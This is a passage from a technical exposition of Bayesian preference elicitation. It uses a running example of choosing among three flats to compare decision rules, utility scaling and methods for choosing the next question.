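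A more formal argument for maximising expected utility uses a representation theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out. If someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function for which they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. Under one standard axiom, independence, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Meacham and Weisberg argue that such theorems cannot justify maximising expected utility. They seem right that the theorem alone cannot, since it supports the conclusion only to the extent that the axioms are justified. Lara Buchak rejects maximising expected utility itself, because many people avoid risk in ways that it cannot reproduce with any utility function.

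Another problem is that the theorem is about utilities that describe choices between lotteries, but the person has only compared flats they could have for certain. Someone might agree that going from 3.4 to 5.5 points is as big an improvement as going from 5.5 to 7.6, and still refuse an even gamble between 3.4 and 7.6 when they could have 5.5 for sure. Their comparisons of flats would not reveal this, but the lottery questions of traditional decision analysis would, because a utility function derived from the answers includes the person's attitude to risk.

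A service that advises thousands of people can justify maximizing posterior expected utility by its long-run results, since this gives its users the most utility in total if the posteriors are right. This justification is weaker for someone renting one flat. It also requires comparing utility between people, which is harder than comparing it between the possible preferences of one person.

### When the posterior mean is enough

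If utility is a weighted sum, the average passes through to the weights:

$$\mathrm{EU}(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k x_k\Big] = \sum_k \mathbb{E}[w_k]\, x_k = u(x; \mathbb{E}[w])$$

The program can therefore recommend the flat that is best under the posterior mean. After the answer "A over B", the mean weight on quiet is 0.694, which gives A a utility of $2 + 7 \times 0.694 = 6.86$, as before. A program that was certain of the weight 0.694 would make the same recommendation. The posterior's spread around its mean affects whether the program should ask another question, but not which flat it should recommend now.

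The posterior mean of the weights is enough to choose an option if utility is linear in the weights, even if it isn't linear in the scores. Among the forms that Viappiani and Boutilier list, the sum of logarithms $\sum_k w_k \log x_k$ meets this condition. So does the ordered weighted average, which sorts an option's scores and gives one weight to the lowest score, another to the second lowest, and so on. The mean is also enough for an ideal-point model, in which the unknown $w$ is the person's ideal option and utility is minus the squared distance to it. Expected utility is then minus the squared distance to the mean of $w$, minus the variance of $w$, which is the same for every option.

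The shortcut fails for many other forms. Suppose the utility of a prize of $x$ is $(x/100)^r$, and $r$ is equally likely to be 0.5, which makes the person cautious about gambles, or 1.5, which makes them fond of gambles. They can choose between 47 for sure and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 for any positive $r$. The sure prize has a utility of 0.686 if $r = 0.5$ and 0.322 if $r = 1.5$, which averages 0.504, so the program should recommend it. If the program replaced $r$ by its mean of 1, the sure prize would have a utility of only 0.47, and the program would recommend the gamble instead. The curve $0.47^r$ bends upwards, so its average over two values of $r$ is higher than its value at their midpoint.

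The choice of form can also change the recommendation even when no comparison between flats could distinguish the forms. The product $x_1^{w_1} x_2^{1-w_1}$ ranks the flats in the same way as its logarithm, $w_1 \log x_1 + (1-w_1)\log x_2$, for any weight. Suppose the weight on quiet is 0.8 with probability 0.75 and 0.5 with probability 0.25. The average of the product is 6.06 for A and 6 for C, so a program that averages the product recommends A. The average of the logarithm is 1.784 for A and 1.792 for C, so averaging the logarithm leads the program to recommend C instead.

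### The problem of a common scale

The representation theorem fixes a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that the program can multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add a constant without changing any preference between lotteries. When several candidate utility functions are in play, the program could transform each of them differently:

$$u'(x; w) = a(w)\, u(x; w) + b(w), \qquad a(w) > 0$$

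The constants $b(w)$ do not affect the recommendation, because they add the same amount to every option's expected utility. Doubling the multiplier $a(w)$ for one candidate, however, has the same effect on the recommendation as doubling that candidate's probability relative to the others.

A natural-looking choice is to make every candidate utility function run from 0 for the worst of the three flats to 1 for the best. If the program does this after "A over B" and keeps the posterior as it was, flat C overtakes flat A:

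| Weight on quiet | Posterior probability | A, rescaled | B, rescaled | C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0 | 1 | 0.619 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.657 | 1 | 0 | 0.619 |
| Expected utility | | 0.657 | 0.010 | 0.746 |

On the original scale, the best and worst flats are half a point apart under a weight of 0.5 and 4.2 points apart under the other two weights. Rescaling therefore makes differences under the weight of 0.5 count 8.4 times as much as before, relative to differences under the other two.

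Even the usual ways of writing a weighted sum lead to different recommendations, although they describe the same three possible people with the same probabilities. If the two weights add up to 1, the program recommends C before asking any questions. If it instead fixes the weight on the commute at 1, the weight on quiet becomes 0.25, 1 or 4. Flats A, B and C then have expected utilities of 17.75, 12.5 and 16.5, so A wins. If it fixes the weight on quiet at 1, B wins by the same margin.

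More answers cannot settle which convention is right without a further assumption, because a change in a candidate's multiplier $a(w)$ can always be offset by a change in its answer precision $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were the same under every candidate, more mistakes would mean smaller stakes, so the answers would be evidence about the scale. But people who are tired or in a hurry can also make mistakes about things that matter a great deal to them.

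#### Boutilier's analysis

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, examined a rule that averages utility over the outcomes of a decision and then over the utility functions the person may have. These two averages are why the title repeats "expected". Boutilier showed that decisions made this way are sensitive to how the utility functions are represented, and used the axioms of decision theory to work out when such decisions make sense.

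His main condition is extremum equivalence. Every candidate utility function must have the same best and worst outcomes, and the program must give each of these two outcomes a utility that does not vary between candidates. The program can then treat its uncertainty as a two-stage lottery, which first draws a utility function and then an outcome, and apply the ordinary axioms to the whole lottery.

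The three flats do not meet the condition, because B is best under one weight, C under another and A under the third. But weights that add up to 1 do meet it if the outcomes include two imaginary flats, one that scores (10, 10) and one that scores (0, 0). The first is then best under every weight, with a utility of 10, and the second is worst, with a utility of 0. The original scale is therefore better justified than the rescaled one, but it assumes that getting the perfect flat instead of the worst one matters equally under every weight. Someone who cares only about quiet could easily have more at stake overall than someone who cares moderately about both criteria.

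#### Replies to the problem

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, drops the requirement that all candidates share a best and a worst outcome, since one candidate might rank apples above bananas and another the reverse. Houlding instead compares pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the preferences the person has when they receive it. For the flats, the program could ask someone to imagine two prospects. In one, they get flat A and have a weight of 0.5 on quiet. In the other, they have a weight of 0.8 and get A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. On the original scale they should be indifferent when $p = 0.5$, and on the rescaled one when $p = 0$. The question therefore distinguishes the two scales, but it is hard to know how useful an answer would be, because people cannot choose their preferences and so never face such a choice.

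Ahn and Sarver found a way to get the scale from real choices. In the model of Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, someone first chooses a menu, without knowing what they will want later, and then chooses an option from it. The value of a menu $M$ is

$$V(M) = \sum_s \mu(s) \max_{x \in M} U_s(x)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of having the tastes $s$. Choices between menus reveal only the product of $\mu(s)$ and the size of $U_s$, but how often the person later acts on each set of tastes reveals $\mu(s)$ itself. Dividing one by the other gives the relative sizes of the utilities. For example, suppose someone choosing between shortlists of flats gives equal importance to the possibility of needing quiet and the possibility of needing a short commute. If they later turn out to need quiet twice as often, the commute must matter twice as much to them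 on the occasions when they need it.

The method works only if the person correctly anticipates their future tastes. Ahn and Sarver express this as two conditions. If adding an option makes a menu more attractive, the person should sometimes choose that option from the menu. If the person sometimes chooses an option, other than to break a tie, adding it should make the menu more attractive.

*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Dean and McNeill, 2014) reports an experiment in which people chose between menus of work contracts and then decided how much effort to put in. Of the participants, 48% strictly preferred to keep options open, and Ahn and Sarver's model described the link between menu choices and later effort choices well. This supports the model for people who do not know what they will want. In most preference elicitation, however, the program is uncertain about the person's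 utility function, and the person may not be. Someone who has always cared mainly about quiet will never act on the other candidate weights, so their choices provide no evidence about the size of utility under those weights.

Money is a more practical yardstick. Ahn and Sarver mention a model by Schenone that adds a monetary prize and assumes that its utility does not depend on the person's tastes. With rent as a third criterion, a program could give every candidate the same utility per euro and measure all differences in rent. Like setting the weight on the commute to 1, this is a convention, and it depends on the assumption that money matters equally to every candidate. A candidate who wants quiet very badly can also be described as one who cares little about money.

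System designers often just choose a scale. *MORAL* (2022) presents a method that learns from pairwise preferences how to weight several reward functions. It divides each reward function by the total that a policy trained on that function alone achieves. The stated reason is that, without a common scale, one answer about a reward with large values could eliminate much of the posterior. The division also sets what one unit of each criterion means, and therefore what equal weights mean.

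The problem is worse when the candidates use different formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that divides its confidence among several ethical theories and averages their evaluations. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much influence. According to the paper, it is doubtful that utilitarianism and duty-based ethics have a common scale at all. Candidate weights for one person's choice of flat at least apply to the same criteria and scores.

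#### How much the scale matters in practice

A program can calculate how far the scale would have to change to alter its recommendation. After "A over B", C overtakes A only if differences under the weight of 0.5 count more than 6.2 times as much as differences under the other two weights. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 made them count 8.4 times as much, so C overtook A. If the person then says "A over C", the posterior becomes 0.001, 0.187 and 0.812, and the threshold rises to about 14, so A wins on the rescaled utilities too, by 0.812 to 0.690. Once the same option is best under every weight that still has appreciable probability, hardly any reasonable scale will change the choice.

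Rescaling by the available options can also change the recommendation when a rejected option disappears. In the table above, C beats A. If B, which the person has just rejected, leaves the market, C becomes the worst flat under a weight of 0.8, and its rescaled utility there falls from 0.619 to 0. A then wins by 0.657 to 0.343, so the program switches from C to A. A scale tied to fixed reference points, such as the imaginary flats that score 0 and 10 on everything, avoids this.

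### Rival rules

The alternatives to expected utility mostly lead to the same recommendation among the three flats, but for different reasons. The minimax regret calculation in the table assumes that the answer is free of error, so it excludes the weight of 0.2.

| Rule | Before any question | After "A over B" | Needs probabilities | Needs a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | C | A | yes | yes |
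| Best under the most probable weights | three-way tie | A | yes | no |
| Best worst-case utility (maximin) | C | C | no | yes |
| Minimax regret | C | A | no | yes |
| Minimax expected regret | C | A | yes | yes |

#### The most probable weights

A program can pick the weights with the highest posterior probability and recommend the best option under them. This avoids comparing scales across utility functions, but it ignores how the options do under the other weights. If the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, the rule uses 0.8 and recommends A, although A's expected utility is 5.8 and C's is 6.

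With continuous weights, a recommendation based on the posterior's peak also depends on how the program expresses the weights. With a flat prior between 0 and 1 on the weight for quiet, the posterior density after "A over B" is highest at a weight of 1, which favours A. If the program expresses the same posterior in terms of the ratio of the two weights, the peak moves to a ratio that corresponds to a weight of about 0.55 on quiet, where C is best. Each option's expected utility is the same in both forms.

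#### Minimax regret

Minimax regret uses only the set $W$ of weights that are still possible. The maximum regret of an option is the most that the person could lose by getting it instead of their true best option, and the rule recommends the option for which this is smallest:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{w \in W}\ \max_{y}\ \big[u(y; w) - u(x; w)\big]$$

Before any question is asked, the maximum regret is 4.2 for A and B and 1.6 for C. After the decision-maker gives an error-free answer that they prefer A to B, the maximum regret is 0.5 for A and still 1.6 for C, so the recommendation changes from C to A.

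Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) make the best case for this rule in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*. Besides the practical difficulties with priors, they point out that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it turns out badly. Clients who used such systems for procurement did not want to miss possible savings, even if that was unlikely, and wanted a guarantee about how much they could lose. Maximum regret provides that guarantee. If the answer was correct, the person with the flats loses at most half a point by taking A, however the probability is divided between 0.5 and 0.8.

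The guarantee no longer holds if the answer was a mistake. A person with a weight of 0.2 who gets A loses 4.2 points. The program could keep 0.2 in the set to be safe, but then A's maximum regret stays at 4.2 and the rule still recommends C, even after a hundred answers in favour of A.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge two older objections to the rule. The first is that it is too cautious. They reply that a few well-chosen questions often lower the maximum regret so far that the recommendation is provably optimal or close to it, which is a fair reply if people answer without error. The second is that an option nobody will choose can affect the choice between the others. Suppose the weight on quiet lies between 0.35 and 0.8 and only A and C are on offer. The maximum regret is 1.55 for A and 1.6 for C, so the rule recommends A. Adding flat B raises A's maximum regret to 2.1 but doesn't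 change C's, so the rule recommends C. This cannot happen with expected utility as long as the scale doesn't depend on the other options, because each option's score then depends only on the option itself.

Minimax regret also has the common-scale problem, because it compares losses under different weights. When the utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the three flats, an error-free answer of "A over B" leaves A with a maximum regret of 1 and C with 0.38, so the recommendation returns to C.

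#### Minimax expected regret

A compromise is to keep the posterior but guard against the most dangerous rival. Bourdache and colleagues define the pairwise expected regret of $x$ against $y$ as

$$\mathrm{PER}(x, y) = \int \max\{0,\ u(y; w) - u(x; w)\}\, p(w)\, dw$$

The pairwise expected regret of an option against a rival $y$ counts the cases in which $y$ is better and ignores those in which it is worse. An option's maximum expected regret is the largest of these values over all its rivals, and the program recommends the option with the smallest maximum expected regret.

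With only two options, the rule always agrees with expected utility, because $\mathrm{PER}(x, y) - \mathrm{PER}(y, x)$ is exactly the expected utility of $y$ minus that of $x$. With more options, they can disagree. Suppose the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. A has an expected utility of 6.24 and C has 6. But A's expected regret against B is 1.05, while C's largest expected regret, which is against A, is 0.96, so the rule recommends C. If B were not available, it would recommend A. The person thus loses 0.24 points of expected utility because of a flat that the rule would never recommend. It is hard to see what the person gains in return, because the rule, unlike minimax regret, offers no worst-case guarantee.

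#### Aversion to bad outcomes

The University of Toronto lecture notes *2534 Lecture 2* define Wald's maximin rule as choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. The rule recommends C both before and after the answer "A over B". It would recommend C even if the weight of 0.2 were ruled out, because A's worst case would then be 5.5, still below C's.

Buchak's own alternative to expected utility is more moderate. It starts from an option's worst possible utility and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, A scores 4.57 before any question, well below C's 6. After "A over B" it scores

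$$3.4 + 0.990^2 \times 2.1 + 0.657^2 \times 2.1 = 6.36$$

and wins. With the fourth power instead of the square, it scores 5.81 and C wins.

The person should decide how cautious the recommendation is, and the program can learn their preference by asking about lotteries. If it has already used lotteries to measure utility, adding a cautious rule may count the same risk aversion twice. If it has only asked for comparisons between flats, the answers don't show that the weighted sum is the right quantity to average, and the person may want some caution.

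### Very large option sets

With three flats, a program can score every option. In a knapsack problem, an option is any collection of items that fits within a weight limit. With 100 items there may be about $2^{99}$ such collections, so the program has to search for the best one without listing them all.

Expected utility has a large practical advantage here if utility is linear in the weights. The program replaces the unknown weights with their posterior means, which gives each item a single value, and then solves one knapsack problem. Standard software easily solves problems of that size.

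Minimax expected regret takes more work, since every collection may have a different strongest rival. Bourdache and colleagues solve it in steps:

1. Start with a small set of rival collections.
2. Find the collection with the smallest maximum expected regret against the rivals in that set.
3. Search all feasible collections for the strongest rival to the one just found.
4. If that rival is already in the set, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

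Both searches are integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. For each sampled set of weights, a yes-or-no variable records whether the rival is better under those weights. To save time, the method groups 100 samples into 20 clusters and uses the centre of each. The person then compares the provisional recommendation with its strongest rival.

#### The knapsack experiment

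Bourdache and colleagues tested this on 50 random knapsack problems with 100 items and five objectives. Each simulated decision-maker cared about only one objective, and the program was not given this information. Answers followed a probit model, and at the highest noise level 24% of them were wrong. The program asked at most 15 questions. A recommendation's score was its true utility divided by that of the best possible collection.

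At that noise level, the Bayesian method scored at least 0.95 in three quarters of the problems from the sixth question onwards. A method that assumed error-free answers and minimised ordinary maximum regret asked fewer questions, but it never scored above 0.94 and stayed at or below 0.90 in three quarters of the problems. The Bayesian method's average final score was at least 0.98 both when 16% of the answers were wrong and when none were. It needed about four seconds between questions.

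Even an uninformed recommendation does well on such problems, because light items are worth taking whatever the person cares about. A rough calculation based on how the researchers generated the items suggests that weighting all five objectives equally, without asking any questions, would score about 0.9. The error-free method therefore seems to have gained almost nothing from its questions, while the Bayesian method closed at least half of the remaining gap in most problems.

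The baseline matters even more in the second test, which assigned 50 agents to five shared resources. The average score in the worst case was about 0.86 from the fourth question onward. If the costs were uniformly distributed, random assignment would score about the same.

The knapsack result is good evidence that a method should allow for mistaken answers, at least when the mistakes follow the assumed model, as they did here. It is not evidence that minimax expected regret works better than expected utility, because both methods in the comparison chose a collection by limiting regret against the strongest alternative. Bourdache and colleagues did not try recommending the collection with the highest expected utility under the same posterior, though that would be easy to test.

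#### Options with continuous features

Some options have continuous features, such as a flight's travel time, and conditions that connect those features. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) describes CLEO, a program for such cases. CLEO builds the utility function from weighted logical conditions, such as "the flight and the trip to the airport take at most five hours together" or "there is a garden if no park is nearby". A solver then finds the option with the greatest total weight of satisfied conditions.

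CLEO keeps no posterior. After each round of comparisons it fits one set of weights, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and recommends the best option under that set. On a task with only yes-or-no features, it did better than a Bayesian method that recommends by expected utility. Campigotto and colleagues attribute this to CLEO's ability to learn how features interact, so the result is stronger evidence about the form of the utility function than about the rule for choosing a recommendation.

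The more options there are, the more a single fitted utility function tends to overestimate the utility of the option it ranks highest. A search through $2^{99}$ collections is therefore likely to recommend one that disappoints the person. Posterior expected utility does not have this bias if the prior and the response model are right, because the average true utility of the recommended option then equals its expected utility, however many options there were. If the model is wrong, the search again favours options whose utility the model overestimates, as happens when AI developers over-optimise a reward model.

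## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

The expected utility of the recommended option can also guide the choice of questions. Before asking anything, the program can work out what it would recommend after each possible answer and how good that recommendation would be. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a query $q$ is the average improvement over recommending without asking:

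$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, \max_x \mathrm{EU}(x \mid a) \;-\; \max_x \mathrm{EU}(x)$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $a$. If the model is right, EVOI is never negative, because the program can always keep its old recommendation.

In the flats example with logistic answers and $\gamma = 1$, the program starts by recommending flat C, which has an expected utility of 6. The two kinds of pairwise query compare as follows:

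| Query | Answer | Probability | New recommendation | Its expected utility | EVOI of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | 0.500 | A | 6.86 | 0.859 |
| | B | 0.500 | B | 6.86 | |
| A or C? | A | 0.426 | A | 6.75 | 0.568 |
| | C | 0.574 | B | 6.43 | |

The best question compares A with B and leaves out C, the current favourite. C is the safe choice for a program that does not know the weights, and asking about A and B reveals whether the person cares more about quiet or the commute. By symmetry, comparing A with C is worth the same as comparing B with C. If the person prefers C to A, the program recommends B, because someone who turns down the quiet flat probably cares more about the commute.

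If the program could learn the weight exactly, the expected utility of its recommendation would be 7.07, so questions can raise expected utility by at most 1.07 points. One comparison of A with B achieves 80% of that gain. Allowing the person to answer "slightly" or "much" raises the query's EVOI to 0.917, because the program now goes back to recommending C after a "slightly" answer.

### Information about the weights

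A common alternative is to pick the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, and the expected reduction is the information gain:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H\big(p(w)\big) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, H\big(p(w \mid a)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_w p(w) \log_2 p(w)$$

For the three flats, both measures pick the same question. Comparing A with B yields 0.593 bits, and comparing A with C yields 0.327.

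Information gain and EVOI can favour different questions because information gain doesn't take the decision into account. Suppose the program has narrowed the weight on quiet to 0.5, 0.65 or 0.95, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the person answers without error. The program could ask whether one more point of quiet is worth more than four more points of commute. The answer would separate 0.95 from the other two weights and yield 0.971 bits, but the program would recommend flat A either way, so the EVOI is zero. Asking the person to compare A with C yields only 0.722 bits, but its EVOI is 0.1, because one time in five the answer changes the recommendation from A to C, which is half a point better for that person.

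Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, make the same objection to information gain, that often only a small part of the information matters for the recommendation. A simulation in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* shows how much this can matter. One method chose comparisons to estimate the priorities of all options as precisely as possible on average. Another, ALEC, compared the current leader with the highest-ranked option it had not yet been compared with. With 15 options and a medium noise level, after 15 questions beyond the starting set, ALEC found the best option in 68.2% of runs, compared with 60.6% for the precision-based method and 61.4% for random questions.

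Still, information gain is often easier to compute, and it makes sense when the options are not fixed yet. Someone who expects new flats to come onto the market every week benefits from accurate estimates of their weights, even if that accuracy does not affect today's choice.

#### Polyhedral methods

The polyhedral method, a set-based method that Toubia and colleagues developed for market research in 2003 and 2004, reduces uncertainty by shrinking the region of weights that the answers still allow. It finds a centre of this region and the direction in which the region is longest. It then looks for two products whose dividing hyperplane passes through the centre, roughly at right angles to that direction, so that either answer removes about half of the region.

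With two criteria, this means halving an interval of possible weights. For the flats, comparing A with B makes the first cut, at a weight of 0.5. If the person prefers A, the next cut is at 0.75, which doesn't help with this decision because A is best on both sides. Comparing A with C, which cuts at 4/7, would settle the choice.

Until recently nobody had proved that the region always shrinks to a single point, according to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*. Successive cuts can be almost parallel, which leaves the region long and thin. The paper's method reverses the usual order by first choosing a cut and then constructing two options that produce it. Each round makes one cut per dimension of the region, all at right angles to each other and through the centre of the smallest ball enclosing the region. The paper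 proves that the region's diameter then falls by at least a constant factor per round. In its numerical tests with linear utility, the new method converged about as fast as the old one, so its advantage there is mainly the guarantee of convergence. The method still requires error-free answers, and the person has to judge invented options.

Bayesian versions of the polyhedral method allow for errors in the answers. They choose questions that minimise a function of the determinant of the posterior covariance matrix, which measures the volume of the region where the weights probably lie. Like information gain, this criterion does not depend on which options are available.

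### The best shortlist is also the best question

Many systems show people a shortlist and let them pick. The shortlist is both a recommendation, which should contain something the person likes, and a question, which should reveal what the person prefers. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, with error-free answers, the best set of $k$ options to recommend is also a best set of $k$ options to ask about, so the two goals do not conflict.

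Suppose the person always picks their true favourite from a set $S$. If the program recommends the whole set, the person can expect

$$\mathrm{EUS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x \in S} u(x; w)\Big]$$

which Viappiani and Boutilier call the expected utility of selection. If the program uses $S$ as a question instead, it learns which option $x$ the person picked, and then recommends the best option overall given that answer, $y_x$. The expected result is

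$$\mathrm{EPU}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} P(x)\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(y_x; w) \mid x\big]$$

This is the EVOI plus a constant, the expected utility of the current recommendation. Let $T(S)$ be the set of all the $y_x$. The proof needs two inequalities:

- $\mathrm{EUS}(S) \le \mathrm{EPU}(S)$, because after the answer $x$ the program could simply recommend $x$.
- $\mathrm{EPU}(S) \le \mathrm{EUS}(T(S))$, because someone who chooses freely from $T(S)$ does at least as well as someone who receives $y_x$.

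If $S^*$ is the best set to recommend, it follows that for every other set $S$ of the same size

$$\mathrm{EPU}(S) \le \mathrm{EUS}(T(S)) \le \mathrm{EUS}(S^*) \le \mathrm{EPU}(S^*)$$

so no other set is a better question than $S^*$.

For the flats, the best pair to recommend is {A, B}, with an expected utility of 6.9. Shortlisting the two flats with the highest individual expected utilities would pair C with A or B, which gives only 6.53. All three pairs are equally good questions when answers are error-free, each with an EVOI of 0.9. The theorem therefore guarantees that the best shortlist is also a best question, but not that every best question is a good shortlist.

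The proof also gives a way to improve a question, because replacing $S$ with $T(S)$ never makes it worse. If the program starts from {A, C}, it would recommend A after the answer "A" and B after the answer "C", so the step turns {A, C} into {A, B}. With $\gamma = 1$, that raises the EVOI from 0.568 to 0.859. Viappiani and Boutilier repeat the step until the set stops changing and call this query iteration. It can stop before it reaches the best set. In one of their small examples, which uses minimax regret instead of probabilities, query iteration on sets of three options can end at three different sets depending on where it starts, and only one of them is the best.

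#### With logistic noise

When people make mistakes, a shortlist loses some of its value, because they sometimes pick the worse option. Under the logistic model, a person choosing between two options that differ by $d$ points loses $d$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{\gamma d})$. The expected loss is

$$\frac{d}{1 + e^{\gamma d}} \;\le\; \frac{0.279}{\gamma}$$

with the maximum at $d \approx 1.28/\gamma$. Smaller differences cost little when the person gets them wrong, and people rarely get larger ones wrong.

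This limits how far the theorem can fail for pairs. Even with noisy answers, $\mathrm{EPU}(S)$ cannot exceed what an error-free person would get by choosing from $T(S)$. A noisy person choosing from $T(S)$ gets at most $0.279/\gamma$ less than an error-free person would, and using $T(S)$ as a question is at least as good as letting the noisy person choose from it. The improvement step can therefore lower the EVOI by at most $0.279/\gamma$, and the best pair to recommend, used as a question, is worse than the best question by at most the same amount.

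With $\gamma = 1$, the bound is 0.279 points, which is small enough to be useful when the EVOI is 0.859. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it is 2.79 points, which exceeds the value of perfect information, so the bound guarantees nothing. The noise term in Vendrov and colleagues' statement of the theorem is much looser because it depends on the absolute level of utility. For the step from {A, C} to {A, B} with $\gamma = 1$, it allows a loss of 3.96 points.

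### Finding a good question quickly

A set of 20 options contains 190 pairs, and a set of a million contains about 500 billion, so searching every pair soon becomes too slow.

Guo and Sanner tested a shortcut that always includes the current favourite in the pair, which reduces the number of pairs for 20 items from 190 to 19. The time needed to choose a question fell from 10.4 seconds to 1.0. The shortcut lost very little, because from the third question on, the full search always chose a pair that included the favourite. In the flats example, the shortcut would lower the first question's EVOI from 0.859 to 0.568, which fits their finding that the restriction matters only at the start.

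The full search was too slow for their two larger datasets (120 computers and 506 houses), so they could make this comparison only on the 20 synthetic items. On all three datasets, the restricted method was among the best at reducing the loss from a wrong recommendation, averaged over 20 simulated users. Their measure of value is also an approximation to EVOI. It measures the reduction in expected loss against the single most threatening rival, with the favourite's utility treated as known.

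#### Greedy search

A greedy program builds the set one option at a time, adding whichever option most raises the expected utility of selection. An option adds less to a set that already contains others, a property called submodularity. Because of this property, a pair chosen greedily has at least 75% of the best pair's value when utilities are nonnegative and choices are error-free.

That guarantee can be weak because it applies to the total utility, not to the improvement. For the flats, the guaranteed value is only 75% of 6.9, or 5.2, which is less than the 6 points that C offers without any question. The greedy method does better than this, picking C first, then A or B, and reaching 6.53. It cannot reach {A, B} because it never drops C, but one improvement step from its result does.

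#### Gradients for large catalogues

Vendrov and colleagues extended the search to catalogues of up to a million items. They temporarily allow any combination of features, including items that do not exist. The expected posterior utility then changes smoothly with the features of the items in the question, so the program can improve the question by gradient ascent. To return to real items at the end, the program applies one improvement step, which always produces real items. Simply replacing each invented item with its nearest real neighbour can ruin the question, for example if the two neighbours differ only in a feature that reveals nothing.

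The simulated users answered according to a logistic model. On 5,000 synthetic items with ten features, the gradient method needed five questions to reduce average regret from 10.45 to 1.0, while query iteration and greedy search each needed seven. On 1,682 films, all three methods and an exhaustive search over all pairs needed six questions to cut regret to a tenth of its initial value. A much simpler rule, which draws two candidate users from the posterior and asks about the favourite film of each, needed five.

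| Time per question | Greedy | Slower gradient version | Faster gradient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 films, pairs | 0.01 s | 2.56 s | 0.88 s |
| 1 million books, pairs | 4.26 s | 2.96 s | 0.94 s |
| 1 million books, sets of five | 17.62 s | 3.14 s | 1.00 s |

The gradient method is thus faster only for very large catalogues, where the quality of its questions depended on the starting point. On a set of 200,000 books, its first question had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods. The times in the table come from a type of starting point that led to worse recommendations on the book data.

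People can also find it hard to compare two complete items, such as films, or impossible if they have seen neither. Vendrov and colleagues therefore adapted the method to questions about a few features, such as comedy or drama, with everything else equal.

#### An exact formula for pairs

In Bayesian optimisation, where programs search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, EVOI is called the knowledge gradient. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for it when the answers are pairwise comparisons, the beliefs are Gaussian and the response model is probit. Earlier work had used approximations because the posterior after an answer is not Gaussian. An exact formula is possible because EVOI requires only the posterior mean of each option's utility. When utility is a weighted sum, the moment-matching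 update already gives that mean exactly after a single probit answer. Wu and Gardner's version also covers Gaussian processes. The program computes the posterior means for each possible answer, takes the highest mean in each case, and averages the two, weighted by the probability of each answer.

With the Gaussian prior from the worked moment-matching update, the answer "A over B" raises A from 5.5 to 6.08, and "B over A" does the same for B, so the query is worth 0.08 points. Comparing A with C is worth nothing, because even if the person says they prefer A, flat C stays ahead by 5.89 to 5.85.

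Wu and Gardner tested the exact knowledge gradient on six standard test functions with two to seven input variables, with 20 runs each. They set the noise so that 10% or 30% of comparisons among the best 1% of inputs came out wrong. The exact knowledge gradient beat every other method on all but one function at the lower noise level, and was competitive at the higher level. One of the other methods chose the pair with the highest expected utility for its better member, which is the expected utility of selection for a person who makes no mistakes. That rule is optimal without noise, by the theorem about shortlists. In a case study with error-free answers, it finished slightly closer to the optimum than the exact knowledge gradient, with a gap of 0.0182 against 0.0191. The exact knowledge gradient had assumed noisy answers, so it avoided comparing inputs that were close together.

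### Planning several questions ahead

EVOI as defined above is myopic: it values each question as if it were the last. This can be a serious mistake when answers are unreliable. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 in the flats example, a single answer "A over B" raises A's expected utility only to 5.79, so the program would still recommend C. No other single comparison changes the recommendation either, so every question has an EVOI of zero and a myopic program would recommend C without asking anything. But two answers in favour of A, with independent errors, would raise A's expected utility to 6.06 and change the recommendation.

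*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which no single question is useful by itself, even though errors are rare. Six outcomes form a ring. A person values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other four at about 0.05, but the program does not know which two the person prefers. Six risky decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a safe seventh decision is worth about 0.75. If the program learns that the person likes outcome 1, the expected value of the best risky decision rises to 0.725, just below the safe one. No single answer changes the recommendation, so the myopic program takes the safe option. If it also learned that the person likes outcome 2, it could recommend a decision worth 0.95.

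With error-free answers, a good series of questions identifies the pair in an average of 2.7 questions. At Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, the total penalty is about 0.05 and the gain is 0.20.

To find such a series, Boutilier treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the program either asks a question or makes a final recommendation. The value of holding the beliefs $p$ is

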